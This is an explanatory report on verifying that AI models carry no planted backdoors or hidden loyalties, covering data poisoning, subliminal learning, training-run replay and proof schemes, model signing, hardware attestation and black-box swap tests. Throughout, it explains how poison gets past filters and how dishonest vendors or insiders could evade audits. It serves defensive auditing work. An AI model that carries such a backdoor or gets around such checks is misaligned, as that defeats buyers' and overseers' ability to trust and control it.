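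This casts some doubt on the NSA's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. In these experiments, extra clean data mixed in with the poisoned data had very little effect. Clean training after the last poisoned example did slowly weaken a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so the order of the data may matter. A lineage record would be more useful if it included that order.

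Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, so it is not an estimate of what a secret loyalty would take. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor gets, and they chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with model size, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a constant.

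An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that 0.13% of attempts to plant text in website comment sections would get it into the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 192,000 web pages to get 250 documents in. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

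#### What a very good filter would achieve

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250 documents to work out how accurate a filter would have to be. They assume a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents contain 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poison, one poisoned token in a thousand survives, so the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million, still a tiny share of the corpus.

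This is an extrapolation from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one nearly 400 times larger, and it inherits the gibberish backdoor.

The tiny percentage also makes the attack look easier than it might be. A thousand times 250 documents is 250,000. If only 0.13% of planted comments reached this extra filter, the attacker would have to comment on about 190 million pages to get that many to it. So a filter that good would seriously hinder someone spamming comment sections, but it would be less of an obstacle to a state that could publish whole websites or code repositories.

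The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards clean text. Removing 1% of it would lose about a trillion tokens, and Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to harm a model's abilities. An attacker who learned how the filter worked could also write poison to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want vendors to keep filtering methods secret, even from most of their own staff, which limits how much of the record a vendor would be willing to show a buyer.

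#### When a hash catches the poison

Hashes do stop one cheap attack by outsiders. Some public datasets are lists of links, and the domains behind old links expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the content the link points to. According to the NSA guidance, controlling enough of a dataset for this attack costs around $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the people who compiled the list recorded a hash of each item, the replacement won't match its recorded hash and the vendor can discard it.

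Hashes don't protect against an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before one of its scheduled snapshots, because the hash will match the poisoned snapshot. Pages gathered by a general web crawl have no earlier trusted version to compare them with. The NSA advises organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it for now.

### Data that looks harmless

Auditors who read a sample of the training data can miss a problem completely if a model wrote the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, train a "student" model on the remaining lists, and ask for its favourite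 animal. The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference for cats, although the lists contain only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student towards the teacher. In a simplified version of the argument, let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. A small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between that movement and δ is then a positive multiple of |Jδ|², which can't be negative, whatever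 the input is about.

The shared starting point is important. In the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which had a different base, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Their own experiments extend the effect to backdoors. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The researchers worry that secret loyalties, among other things, might spread this way, but they did not test one.

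It is unclear how much this effect matters for commercial models. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and generally disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. It is therefore a poor tool for an attacker who needs reliability. Even so, an auditor can't clear model-written data just by reading it, and also has to know which model wrote it.

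Even a record that names the author of every training sample may not show where a hidden preference came from. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a student model trained on its own answers and a second model, the judge, only scored them. The student still picked up the judge's hidden preference. A record of authorship would have shown nothing unusual, so lineage has to cover the models that graded the data as well.

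An auditor could also try to screen for hidden traits, but only if records show which teacher model produced which data. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and compared the resulting changes in the weights. Skills differed between datasets, while a hidden trait appeared in all of them to much the same degree. By looking for the most consistent change, they recovered the animal preferences without knowing what to look for. They describe the method as a way of screening because it always flags something, and a person has to work out what it is.

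Other attacks also get past readers and filters. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned samples a language model failed to filter out even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite "inductive backdoors", in which the model arrives at both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising, though neither appears in the training data.

### What records are good for

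Lineage records are most useful against a dishonest employee. Without them, someone could slip a few hundred examples into a post-training dataset and delete them after the run. With an append-only ledger and a second approver, that person has to sign for the addition, persuade or deceive a colleague, and leave a permanent entry. This should deter some people, provided they don't also administer the ledger. A recruited spy whose ordinary job is to add data may still get poisoned examples approved with a plausible explanation, but if anyone discovers them, investigators can look up who added them and when.

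An employee could also weaken a filter so that it misses malicious data supplied by an outside accomplice. The record should therefore cover changes to the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them.

When an outsider poisons the training data, the record can be complete and accurate even though the model is compromised. The record becomes useful once someone finds the poisoning. For example, after Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek, a full lineage record would have let the company list every file from the poisoned repositories and every model trained on them. A government buyer could then have learned which of its systems to withdraw. Without such a record, the vendor has to guess which models are affected, or retrain on data that may also be poisoned.

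Records also help auditors decide what to read, since nobody can read 100 trillion tokens. Auditors might begin with pages that anyone can edit, data from outside contractors, and text written by a model with the same base as the one under review. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to find the samples behind a known bad behaviour than to filter out all poisoned data, though they list even this as an open problem. Lamerton and Roger, who built the narrow loyalty, also tested monitoring the training dataset.

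Records are weakest when the vendor's leaders are behind the loyalty. They control the ledger, the signing keys and the careers of the people who approve changes. They can declare a clean dataset, give the buyer its root, and then train on that dataset plus one they didn't declare. The early commitment stops them from rewriting the declared data later, but it doesn't stop them from adding undeclared data.

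Keeping up a false record is still somewhat difficult, because several employees may have to sign statements they know are untrue, and any of them could expose it. That protection weakens as AI agents take over collecting and preparing data. To guard against deception by a vendor's leaders, a buyer therefore needs a way to check the declared data against the actual training run without relying on the vendor's word.

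## Can an outsider verify a training run?

The most direct way to check a vendor's account of a training run is to repeat the run and compare hashes of the resulting weights. If the hashes match, the declared data and code did produce the model. But two runs with the same data and code seldom give identical weights, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely, so an honest vendor would usually fail this test.

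### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off whatever doesn't fit, so the order of additions can change the answer. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant decimal digits, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0 because the format can't hold −10¹⁶ + 1 exactly and the computer rounds it to −10¹⁶.

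Training consists largely of very long sums. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip's design, the number of chips and sometimes which thread finishes first. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result, and these differences build up because each training step starts from the result of the last.

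In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and turning on the software's deterministic settings. The GPUs still produced different weights. The mismatch can be worse on newer chips that calculate with 4-bit numbers. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using the chipmakers' own libraries. The prediction error at a given step typically differed by about 1% between the two makes of chip, and by up to 20%.

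### Making a run repeatable

Getting the same result twice on the same machines is much easier. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, though its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. It reports that attention, one of the main operations in a language model, can run up to 37.9% slower when made deterministic, and it gives a way to recover some of the speed.

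Vendors have their own reasons to want reproducible training, because bugs are hard to find when repeated runs give different results. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), a project from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to debug large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for pretraining, post-training and everyday use, with minimal slowdown. An auditor could build on work that some vendors have already done.

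However, an outside auditor may not have the vendor's type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by training at a higher precision than the model needed and rounding after each layer's calculation, which removes most of the differences between chips' results. Occasionally two chips' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Just 20 to 25 corrections per training step gave identical weights on every pair of GPUs tested. A dishonest trainer could choose among slightly different models by changing how it rounds, but all of them would come from the declared data, so it couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice this way.

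The company Gensyn avoided the need for a rounding log with OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). It rewrote the operations to add numbers in one fixed order on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. An auditor can start from a published checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through training), replay the next steps on one device and compare hashes.

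CertiSum instead makes the order of addition irrelevant. Four-bit numbers are so coarse that a 32-bit running total can usually hold their exact sum, which is the same in any order. The software checks whether each result meets this condition and recalculates exactly any that might not. On one set of web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more precision than the running total provides.

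| Work | What the researchers trained | Hardware that gave identical results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, pretrained on 400 billion tokens | Designed for NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors | About 5 times the cost of standard software |
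| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | Steps take 11.8–60.5% longer on larger inputs |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". The results in the table support that, but they also show that it slows training. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on most benchmarks.

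### Logs and spot checks

Even when a run is repeatable, repeating all of it is expensive. Most schemes therefore have the vendor keep a log and the auditor check parts of it.

#### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The trainer regularly saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using the same check to confirm that a developer had trained on a shared dataset and nothing else.

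Because hardware differs, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. Several groups later showed that this tolerance makes it possible to forge a log that passes. Proof-of-learning also protects only against a forger who spends less on computing than the original trainer did, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. That limit makes sense for a thief, but a vendor hiding a loyalty might be willing to spend more.

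#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues tried to meet this higher standard. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor hashes its dataset and derives a random seed from the hash. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data would give a completely different order.
2. The vendor saves checkpoints as it trains, then gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
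3. For each segment between checkpoints, the auditor tests the model on about 1% of the text it should have just seen. Models do slightly better on recent training text than on similar text they haven't seen. If that advantage is missing, the checkpoint may be fake or the vendor may have skipped the data.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large jumps in the weights and retrains the suspicious segments.

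The new tests required 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, they detected both logs spliced together from two runs and training segments that left out some of the declared data.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of text that nobody has mentioned. Retraining a segment did reveal the change when the researchers added 5% extra text from another source. But that was about 25 million tokens, because each segment covered about 490 million. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would come to about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times less. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors.

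It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the data don't exist in advance. This is a serious gap, since vendors rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training. Exact replay may fill it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a fully reproducible version of reinforcement learning built by the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models.

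#### Snapshots from the chips

A vendor could also keep an entire run out of its log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records of their large training runs, and inspectors would check that each snapshot belonged to a declared run. Authorities would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

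This is attractive when a vendor's leaders are under suspicion, because the snapshots don't come from the vendor's own log. But Shavit designed the system to catch very large training runs. Training a finished model on a few hundred poisoned examples takes little computing, and could happen between two snapshots or on a few chips outside the system.

### The odds of finding an altered segment

Suppose a vendor logs 10,000 segments and an auditor replays 500 of them at random. Each altered segment has a 95% chance of being missed. If the vendor altered 10 segments, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of replaying at least one. If the vendor altered only one, the chance of replaying it is 5%. To have a 95% chance of replaying an altered segment, the auditor would need to replay about 2,600 segments if 10 were altered and 9,500 if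 only one was.

Even these odds are somewhat optimistic. They hold only if the replay is exact, so that the auditor notices every altered segment it reaches, and if the vendor committed to its checkpoints before learning which ones the auditor would choose.

They also depend on how widely the poison is spread, which the attacker controls. A typical OPEN-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens, so 420,000 tokens of poison would fit into one step. Poison concentrated like this might not work as well as poison spread through the run. Clean training afterwards may also weaken it, as Souly and colleagues found, so an attacker might prefer to poison the last part of the run. An auditor could respond by replaying all of the final segments and sampling the rest.

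Srivastava and colleagues offer a way to settle disputes with little computation, provided the auditor has the resources to repeat the whole training run. The vendor and the auditor each build a hash tree from their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree, halving the possible range each time. With 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons identify the first segment where the two runs differ, and a judge needs to replay only that segment. A vendor that refuses to supply a hash fails the audit. This method would suit a government contract, since neither a contracting officer nor a court could retrain a large model.

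### Proofs that keep the data secret

All the audits above require the vendor to show someone its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this. The vendor commits to the data and to the weights before and after a training step, then produces a cryptographic proof that the declared calculation turns the earlier weights into the later ones. The auditor can check the proof quickly.

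Producing the proof takes the most computation. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second per update. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handles the largest models so far, with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, reports that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

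VeriLoRA covers only the small add-on that LoRA trains. A buyer would have proof that the vendor made the add-on as declared, but not of how the vendor made the model underneath, which might already have a hidden loyalty. If proving a run took a thousand times as much computation as training, a one-month pretraining run would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proof of full training prohibitively expensive for large language models.

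Their own system has "proof of training" in its name, but it lets a vendor prove what score a finished model gets on test text. The vendor commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Government testers without access to the weights might find this useful, because the vendor couldn't substitute a better-behaved model for the test. But it provides no evidence about how the vendor trained the model.

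### How far outsiders have reproduced open models

Fully open models should be the easiest to check. Donaghy and colleagues say that someone with enough resources could follow the published recipe for a model such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin or Pythia and get a similar model, but not the same weights. Getting a similar model wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the original, because a model with a backdoor can be very similar to one without it.

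Outsiders have made partial checks. Choi and colleagues ran their memory tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose developer had published the exact order of the training data. The models did best on the text that, according to the published order, they had just seen. This is good evidence that the published checkpoints came from training on the published data, but the tests would have missed a small undeclared addition to the data.

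OPEN-1B offers much more to check, with a hash for each of its 80,957 training steps and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Gensyn, the company that trained it, ran the training in seven parts and checked its own work by comparing hashes wherever a restarted part repeated earlier steps. At the speeds Gensyn reports, one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay them all. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check individual steps, but their paper reports no results from such audits. Rhyner and colleagues also noted that Gensyn had not reported a replay on a different number of devices. The library that makes the results match is proprietary, so an auditor relies to some extent on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model.

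### What a replay would cost at the frontier

Fully replaying the training of the hypothetical model in Banerjee and Aarne's filter calculation would cost roughly $4 billion, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The model has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²⁷ in total. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and Gensyn measured about 40% of that with standard software on a single machine. At that rate, the replay would take about 2 billion GPU-hours.

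Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth, the cost would fall to about $400 million. Replaying 5% of the run would cost between $20 million and $200 million, depending on how many parameters the model uses per token, and would have a 95% chance of missing a single altered segment.

These figures leave out the extra cost of making results match. Few vendors would accept training that costs five times as much, as OPEN-1B's did. They seem more likely to accept CertiSum's overhead, especially since it was often faster than training with ordinary 16-bit numbers. Using the vendor's own type of chip should add even less overhead, and Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead of NVIDIA's deterministic training software as only 2%. It probably makes more sense for a government auditor to rent or borrow matching hardware than to insist on a replay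 that works on any hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which would also help protect the vendor's secrets.

Storage is another constraint. OPEN-1B's training keeps 10 bytes per parameter for the weights and the running averages that the next step needs. At that rate, each checkpoint of the hypothetical model would take 50 terabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 500 petabytes. A vendor would probably keep fewer, which would make each segment longer and more expensive to replay.

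A large government might be able to afford to replay the full training of a few important models, but it couldn't do this routinely. Choi and colleagues point out that replaying every model would require a government to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

### What a matching replay proves

A perfect match proves that the declared data, code and starting weights produced this model, but not that the data were harmless. OPEN-1B's training data came from four public collections, and Donaghy and colleagues relied mostly on filtering that others had already done. If someone had poisoned a page in one of those collections, every auditor would train on it too and get a matching hash.

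So in the outsider case, a compromised model passes verification. Repeatable training becomes useful once someone suspects particular documents. Investigators could return to the last checkpoint before those documents appeared, continue training without them and see whether the bad behaviour goes away. Because the training is repeatable, they would know that hardware noise hadn't caused any difference.

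Replay helps most against insiders. If an employee adds undeclared data or swaps the weights, the logged checkpoints no longer match what the declared process would produce. The vendor can look for these mismatches itself without revealing anything to outsiders, and at fairly low cost if its training is already deterministic. The check fails if the employee got poisoned examples approved as part of the declared dataset.

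In the leadership case, a full and exact replay stops leaders from declaring one dataset and secretly adding another. They would have to put the loyalty into the declared data or code, where an auditor has some chance of finding it. Such data can look innocent, though, as did the lists of numbers that passed on a love of cats. A partial replay leaves leaders fairly good odds of going undetected. They could also refuse to allow a replay, since none of the civilian buying rules guarantees access to training records. Or they could let auditors verify a clean model and run a different one for the government.

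## How does a buyer know which model is running?

After testers approve a model, the vendor copies the weights into storage, usually compresses them, and loads them onto many servers. Someone could swap in different weights at any of these steps. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence is to sign the approved weights and then check periodically that the model in use still matches them.

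### Signing the files

OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The vendor's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the vendor's private key. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest, a check that fails if even one bit has changed.

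A thief who steals a long-lived private key can sign anything in the vendor's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by issuing a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's account. In a prototype that Google built for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data, Sigstore also recorded every signing in a transparency log, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). An employee who secretly signed a second version would leave an entry in that log. But the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so a contract should specify the type of key and require a log.

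CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, advises vendors to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. The paper tells buyers to check the signature just before loading the model into memory. Many buyers probably skip this check, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that some producers sign their models but that enforcing the check on the serving side is still manual. Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to approve each deployment, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the one they approved.

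Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. Customers can download these models and check the files against their signatures, but a buyer who uses a closed model over the internet has no file to check.

A signature shows who released a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not what the vendor trained the model to do. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The badge shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but not whether anyone poisoned Meta's data. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose tampered libraries carried a valid signature. So checking the signature detects weights that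 an employee swapped after signing, but a model that an outsider poisoned or the vendor's leaders corrupted before signing still has a valid signature.

### SLSA and the build process

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for grading how well a producer can show how it built a piece of software. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | What the producer does | What this protects against |
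|---|---|---|
| L1 | Supplies a record of how it built the package | Mistakes, though the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | Builds on a hosted platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | Isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |

Ordinary software developers can reach the first two levels fairly easily. GitHub offers a service that meets L2, and developers can reach L3 by running their builds through a shared, isolated procedure. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* lists SLSA as part of the company's approach. Anthropic has called SLSA and a government framework for secure software the gold standard for frontier AI development, but that was a recommendation, not evidence that its models meet a particular level.

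SLSA suits the software that runs a model better than the model itself. At L3, an engineer would find it hard to slip different code or weights into a release. L3 doesn't cover whether the training data were clean, and it offers less protection against a vendor's leaders, who may control the build platform and its keys.

### The file that runs may not be the file that was signed

Operators often save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This creates a new file with a new hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

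A buyer can probably check a quantized file by repeating the conversion that produced it. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings, one for how the software rounded numbers and one for how heavily it compressed each part of the model. With those settings, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly. A buyer could therefore require the vendor to record the settings, then redo the conversion and compare hashes. A signature from whoever made the quantized file isn't enough, because a dishonest converter can sign a file that contains a backdoor.

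Even an exact match doesn't guarantee good behavior, because attackers can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone compresses them in the usual way. Government testers should therefore test the compressed version the agency will use.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Signing covers files on a disk. To learn what is running on someone else's server, a buyer needs evidence from the server's chips. Current systems combine a processor feature such as Intel's TDX with a confidential computing mode on NVIDIA's GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the main parts, which fit together roughly like this:

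1. The processor starts a protected environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operator never holds. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode, and the chips encrypt the data that passes between them.
2. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the environment. This hash is called the measurement.
3. That software hashes the weights and loads them only if they match the approved hash. This step is easy to overlook, because the measurement taken at launch covers the software and not necessarily the weights, which are usually loaded later.
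4. The buyer sends a fresh random number. The processor puts it in a report with the measurement and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The GPU produces its own signed report.
5. The buyer checks the signatures, the random number and the measurement, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. Without that connection, the vendor could attest one machine and send the agency's questions to another.

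The measurement is only a hash, so someone the buyer trusts has to review the source code and confirm that it produces software with that hash. Otherwise the buyer could verify which program the server is running without knowing that the program loads the wrong weights.

The slowdown is now small enough to be a weak reason for refusing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard configurations. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%, which matters if a buyer also wants attested training records. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test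 whether the protection holds.

Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections several times. Some tampered with the memory modules, and others intercepted data travelling between the memory and the processor. In the worst cases they extracted signing keys, which an attacker could use to forge reports about software that never ran. Chip makers have generally replied that these features aren't designed to stop physical attacks, though they have issued fixes for some.

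That reply is reasonable for a company worried about a remote hacker or a curious cloud administrator. It is less reassuring in the leadership case, where the suspects may own the building that houses the servers. Attestation would still force them to mount a difficult physical attack instead of just changing a file, and it is much stronger if the servers are in a data centre that the vendor doesn't control.

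### Running an audit inside the protected environment

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using the same hardware to run safety tests without the vendor and the auditor revealing their secrets to each other. The vendor sends encrypted weights into the protected environment, the auditor sends encrypted test questions, and a program that both have inspected runs the test. The environment releases only the result and a signed report that links the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The buyer can then check that the hash of the audited model matches the hash of the model serving its staff.

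An attested audit would let the government use its testing right under GSA's clause without showing the vendor its questions, even when the tests run on the vendor's own servers. It would also make it harder for leaders to show auditors a clean model and serve a different one, provided the agency checks the hash regularly.

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the hardware makers. The method also works best for tests that the two sides can write down in advance. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may need to explore the model's internal activity and change course after each finding, and a vendor might worry that such an open-ended program could leak the model's weights. Attestation also does not improve the audit's questions. If the auditors who missed Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty had asked the same questions inside a protected environment, they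 would have reached the same wrong answer, with secure proof that the audit had produced it.

### Testing a model through its answers

If the vendor offers no attestation, the buyer can still compare the service's answers with answers from a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. They then calculate:

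distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. The auditor works out how large the distance could get by chance and flags the service if the measured distance is larger.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. It detected every swap between different models in the experiments, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. Compression or different settings can also change the answers, so a flag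 doesn't prove a swap. But Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

In one experiment especially relevant to planted loyalties, they trained a Llama model further on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, the test flagged the altered model more than half the time. So careless tampering can leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects. A careful attacker could probably reduce these traces by also training the model to match the original on ordinary questions.

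A dishonest provider may also substitute another model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed for this case. For each prompt, the auditor ranks the service's answer among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the further problem that honest providers run the same model with different settings. The auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, the auditor counts those that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. It falsely flagged honest services at most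 6.9% of the time. The two earlier tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing at that rate of substitution.

The method did badly in one of the settings that matter most to a government buyer, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from the older model, and detected it only 7% of the time when 25% did. A model with a planted loyalty might be even closer to the approved model than a previous release is.

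A provider can also swap models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a test that gives the official model the same conversation history and compares its answers with the service's. The test detected 81% of swaps involving closed models and 90–100% of those involving models that the researchers ran themselves. The paper warns that a provider could make a swap harder to detect by making it later in the conversation.

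All these tests work much better against a provider trying to save money than against one hiding a loyalty. A provider trying to save money has to divert a large share of the traffic to a cheaper model, but one hiding a loyalty might need the model with the hidden loyalty for only one request in 10,000. An auditor who sends 200 random requests would then have about a 2% chance of reaching that model. The provider might also switch models only for certain accounts, so auditors should test through the accounts that staff use.

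For a closed model, it is also difficult to find a trustworthy reference to compare answers against. An agency buying through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. It also cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model. Comparing against the official service doesn't help if the agency suspects the developer itself. The agency could save answers from the day of approval and compare later ones with them, but this would also flag planned updates.

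### Prompts, routers and tools

A model can misbehave even when its weights are the approved ones. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor, and the weights would still match the approved hash. API-TAIL might not detect the new prompt, because it is designed to treat a default system prompt as honest variation.

The same gap exists for templates, which combine the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model receives. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and notes that producers often sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block that attack. OMS can already cover all these files in one manifest, so a contract only has to require it.

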